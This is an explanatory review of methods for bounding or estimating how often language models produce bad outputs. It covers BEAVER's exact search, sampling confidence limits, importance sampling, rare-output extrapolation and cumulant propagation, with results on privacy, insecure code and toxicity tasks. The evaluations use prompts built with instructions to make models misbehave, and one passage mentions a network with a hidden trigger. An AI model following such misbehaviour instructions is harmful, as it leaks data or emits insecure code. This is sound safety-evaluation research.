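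If τ is 0.9, these bounds are inconclusive. However, nothing that follows "rm" or "chmod" can make the response acceptable, so BEAVER can reject both branches at their first token. The upper bound then falls to 0.83, which proves that the requirement fails, and the proof takes three fewer forward passes.

### In what sense the search is optimal

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable unfinished response first reaches a given tolerance in the fewest possible forward passes. Any verifier that reaches the tolerance must expand every unfinished response whose probability exceeds it. A longer response is never more probable than its own beginning, so this order expands only those responses. Fewer than 1/0.001 = 1,000 unfinished responses of any given length can have a probability above 0.001. With a limit of 32 tokens, a tolerance of 0.001 therefore takes fewer than 32,000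 forward passes.

The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved branch, but the total over many branches can still be much larger. In the example, each unresolved branch has a probability below 0.08, and their probabilities sum to 0.33.

BEAVER can also reach a tolerance quickly without reaching a verdict quickly, because its search order doesn't use the checker. Suppose a response can begin in three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and everything in the third branch violates the requirement. A verifier that started with the third branch could refute a threshold of 0.9 at once, but BEAVER would explore the other two first. Wadhwa and colleagues tried two other search rules, which needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many forward passes to finish. With one model on a coding task, the extra passes let these rules prove 65 and 73 prompts safe, compared with BEAVER's 54.

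### Results for five models

BEAVER needs the full list of next-token probabilities, so it works on models whose weights are public or on a developer's own models. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five public models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each. Every prompt combined a request from a benchmark with instructions meant to make the model misbehave.

- **Privacy:** the model completes a list of names and email addresses. The checker rejects any response containing one of 3,294 real addresses from the public archive of Enron emails. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
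- **Code:** the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that the benchmark labels insecure. The checker looks for known insecure patterns. The limit is 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity:** the model finishes a sentence. The checker is a classifier, Detoxify, and it rejects a response if any beginning of it gets a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The limit is again 32 tokens.

A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, and as safe otherwise. A "safe" prompt can therefore still produce a bad response up to one time in ten. The table shows how many of the 300 prompts BEAVER proved risky, proved safe and left undecided.

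| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Verifying a code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random responses. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it proved only 1.2 times as many risky. On privacy, the two verifiers gave nearly the same results, but sampling took about 13 times as many forward passes.

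The sampling verifier in this comparison must also give bounds that are certain to hold. It adds the exact probability of each new response to its bounds, and repeated responses don't improve them. If a model can be toxic in thousands of different wordings, each with a tiny probability, the bounds hardly change. A statistical test that accepts a small risk of error would do far better. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 55 of them were toxic, Hoeffding's inequality would put the toxic rate at 49% or more, with a 0.1% risk of error, which is well above the 10% threshold for a risky prompt. The factor of 7.6 therefore measures BEAVER's advantage over other proofs, and ordinary sampling could easily have reached most of those toxicity verdicts.

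BEAVER's certainty is also limited in practice because the software that runs the model can return slightly different probabilities each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, these differences changed the category of 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts.

### Why proofs of safety are rare

BEAVER proved only about one in seven of the code and toxicity prompts safe. The toxicity figure is low partly because three of the models were in fact unsafe on nearly every prompt. On code, BEAVER left almost half the prompts undecided.

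Proving a prompt safe is harder than proving it risky. To prove a prompt risky, BEAVER must find violations with a total probability above 0.1, and for many checkers one bad word early in a response makes every continuation a violation. To prove a prompt safe, it must find complete, accepted responses with a total probability of 0.9, because a later token can turn an acceptable beginning into a violation. If a model chose between two equally likely tokens at each of 32 steps, it would have 4.3 billion possible responses, and BEAVER would have to check 3.9 billion of them to prove the prompt safe.

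Even refusals are hard to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. In 301 cases, the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended with a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER proved that nine of the answers that followed were risky and only one was safe. It could not classify the other 291 as either, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways.

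The number of prompts proved safe grows slowly with computation. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of prompts proved safe from 24 to 93 and the average number of forward passes from 219 to about 6,100. Answers to ordinary users often run to hundreds of tokens, and the number of plausible wordings is far larger at that length.

The probability of a bad response also depends on how the system samples tokens. The main results use the model's raw probabilities, but many systems sharpen them by dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top token a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.67. With a temperature of 0.7 and only the most probable tokens allowed, BEAVER proved 189 of Qwen3-4B's code prompts safe and left just 9 undecided. These proofs hold only for those settings, which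 anyone who downloads the model can change.

### What the checker misses

The proofs concern the checker's verdicts. The privacy checker has a list of 3,294 addresses and accepts any private address that isn't on it. The code checker reads at most 32 new tokens, so it misses any flaw after them. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Each count is correct for its threshold, but the proof doesn't show which threshold to use.

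A checker can also accept something merely because it is unfinished. For 80 of 164 pieces of reasoning in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted code that passed the check, BEAVER proved the final answer risky. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the final answer included it, so these mismatches don't show that the model planned one thing and did another.

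Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks depend on the same checkers. That is fair, but the checker's errors also change the kind of guarantee the user has. Suppose BEAVER proves that the checker accepts at least 95% of responses, and 3% of the model's responses are bad ones that the checker wrongly accepts. Then at least 92% are acceptable. People have to estimate the 3% by reading a sample of responses, so the 92% figure has sampling error even though the proof has none.

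### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A result for one prompt may not hold when the same request is reworded. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that were not designed to trick the model under test. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in ten million to 28% under the worst rewording.

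BEAVER's verdicts on sampled prompts can support a claim about the whole distribution they came from. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger collection, so the number that BEAVER proves risky follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for such counts, bounds the share of the collection that BEAVER would prove risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on code, BEAVER proved 155 of the 300 prompts risky, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 45.9% to 57.4%.

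Only the lower end is a bound on the share of prompts that are truly risky, because BEAVER left 120 prompts undecided. If all of them were risky, the share in the sample would be 92%. The 4,096 prompts in the collection combine 32 pieces of code with generated instructions to misbehave, so the result does not describe ordinary programmers' requests.

A simpler method is to draw a prompt at random, draw one response to it, check the response and repeat. This estimates the average failure rate over prompts and responses, and it works without access to the model's probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues list several certification methods based on sampling, including work by Isha Chaudhary and colleagues on bias and by Chengxiao Wang and colleagues on conversations. *Lumos* (2025) includes an example that certifies refusals in three-turn conversations, using 1,000 samples and a Clopper–Pearson interval.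 But the average doesn't show how the failures are distributed across prompts. A rate of 1% could mean that every prompt fails one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred always fails. BEAVER's count of risky prompts distinguishes these two cases.

Sampling whole conversations also avoids the weak guarantee that comes from certifying each turn separately. If every turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before, multiplying these bounds guarantees only a probability of about 0.82 that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to tighten this bound by grouping similar conversation states.

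*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree as BEAVER, but looks for harmful responses. The method uses the model's internal activations to guess which branches are likely to lead to them. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot invalidate the result, because the method adds up only the exact probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, so it can show that a model is risky but not that it is safe.

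In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, a budget of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses and gave an upper limit of 4.9% at 95% confidence, about 80,000 times the lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from their harmful examples that the model cannot be certified as safe. That follows only if the permitted probability is zero, since a true rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ would meet a limit of one in a million.

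Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of the method by Nazeri and colleagues on 50 prompts per task. It proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did for both models they tried. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, it proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47. However, the comparison used the 10% threshold, and the method by Nazeri and colleagues is meant for much rarer events.

### When no failure appears

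By the calculation that Blohm uses for rare events, a tester who draws n responses sees no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure probability. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. (The two-sided interval that Nazeri and colleagues use has 0.025 in place of 0.05, which gives about 3.7/n.) A thousand clean responses show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the tester needs about three million responses with no failures.

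Such rare failures matter for widely used models. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means an average of one bad response a day and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Angell and colleagues also show that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that can get a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% had got at least one.

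Importance sampling, which Bastani and colleagues suggested for small groups, also makes rare failures easier to measure. Responses are drawn from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and each failure is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model fails with probability 0.0001, the altered one fails with probability 0.1, and every failure has a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered model will be failures, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would probably find no failures in 500 responses. Angell and colleagues used altered versions of models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

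The result is an estimate, not a bound. If half of the failures are of a kind that the altered version almost never produces, the 500 responses will probably include none of them, and the estimate will be half the true value with nothing in the sample to reveal the error. An automated judge labels the responses as harmful or not, so its errors also affect the estimate.

### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

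Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two approaches on events whose probability they could measure by brute force. They used small language models with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random text. In each event, a particular token was the model's most probable next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens for which this event had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

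Two of their methods use importance sampling on the inputs. The simpler one changes the probability of each input token separately. If p(x) is the original probability of token x at some position, the new one is proportional to

p(x) · exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is an estimate, from the network's gradient, of how much the token raises the target's logit. T sets the strength of the change. With T = 1, a token whose score is higher by 2 becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. The second method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

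The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the network on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how probable the event is under that distribution. It therefore doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. The better of its two versions splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part.

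For example, suppose a failure needs two independent conditions, each with probability one in a thousand. Among 10,000 inputs, about 10 meet each condition, but probably none meets both. Recombining the parts gives 100 million artificial cases, of which 10 × 10 = 100 are failures, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million. But parts can be uncorrelated overall and still depend on each other in rare cases. The true probability is one in a thousand if the two conditions always occur together, and zero if they never do.

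Both versions of importance sampling beat the recombination method on average, and the random walk version was the better of the two on larger models. The simplest extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This penalises an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by only 1.4, which is sensible when the event is dangerous. They also adjusted each method's outputs using tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which a user estimating the probability of an unknown rare event could not do.

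Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling doesn't work when no one can find an input that causes a failure. They give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would not find such an input, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability. A network with a hidden trigger might pose a similar problem.

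Their experiments covered single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent, but later work covers whole responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, without access to the models' internals. The method estimates this probability in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a response above some length, 10% of those exceed a greater length, and 10% of those exceed the limit of interest, the probability is 0.1³ = 0.001. The method takes as few as 200 evaluations, and Eshra and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. They warn against treating the results as failure rates in actual use, because the prompts are strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary.

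*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the worst prompts in a test to the worst that a much larger number of users might send in actual use. If one query in 10,000 has a failure probability above some level, a random sample of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one such query. The extrapolation assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

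### Estimating an average without samples

Wu, Lecomte, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights, without running any inputs through it. The networks are simple chains of layers with random weights.

For example, suppose a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. By the formula that *BNN-DP* uses, its average ReLU output is 0.399. The variance of that output is 0.341. Suppose a neuron in the next layer combines 100 independent outputs like this one, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. Its input has mean 0 and variance 100 · 0.1² · 0.341 = 0.341. This input is approximately Gaussian because it is a sum of many independent terms, so the same formula gives an average ReLU output of about 0.399 · √0.341 = 0.23.

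In a real network the neurons depend on each other and their inputs are not exactly Gaussian. Wu and colleagues correct for this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describes a distribution. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and higher cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Their method, cumulant propagation, computes the cumulants up to some order K, layer by layer. It is exact for weighted sums. For a ReLU or similar function, it uses the first few terms of a series of polynomials. The omitted terms are small in wide networks, and for a fixed depth the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

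Sampling needs about 1/ε² forward passes for a typical error of ε. Each pass takes on the order of n² operations, so the total is on the order of n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only on the order of n/ε². For n = 256 and ε = 1/256, that is 17 million operations instead of 4.3 billion, ignoring constant factors. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. It also requires ε to be at most of order 1/n, but not vanishingly small.

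Their experiments did use the ReLU. At width 256 and equal computation, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, but other steps take most of the running time in the current software.

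Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in the four-layer networks with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3, so the average output became a probability. Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, ordinary sampling is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities around two in a million, a hundred times lower.

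These figures are still estimates. The theorem bounds the squared error only on average over random weights, and only up to an unspecified constant, so it doesn't guarantee a range for any one network. A verifier therefore could not use the result as a certificate, even for a random network.

The theorem does not apply to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate as the weights changed. To handle trained networks, they propose separating the structure that training put into the weights from the part that still looks random. This would probably require a record of the training.
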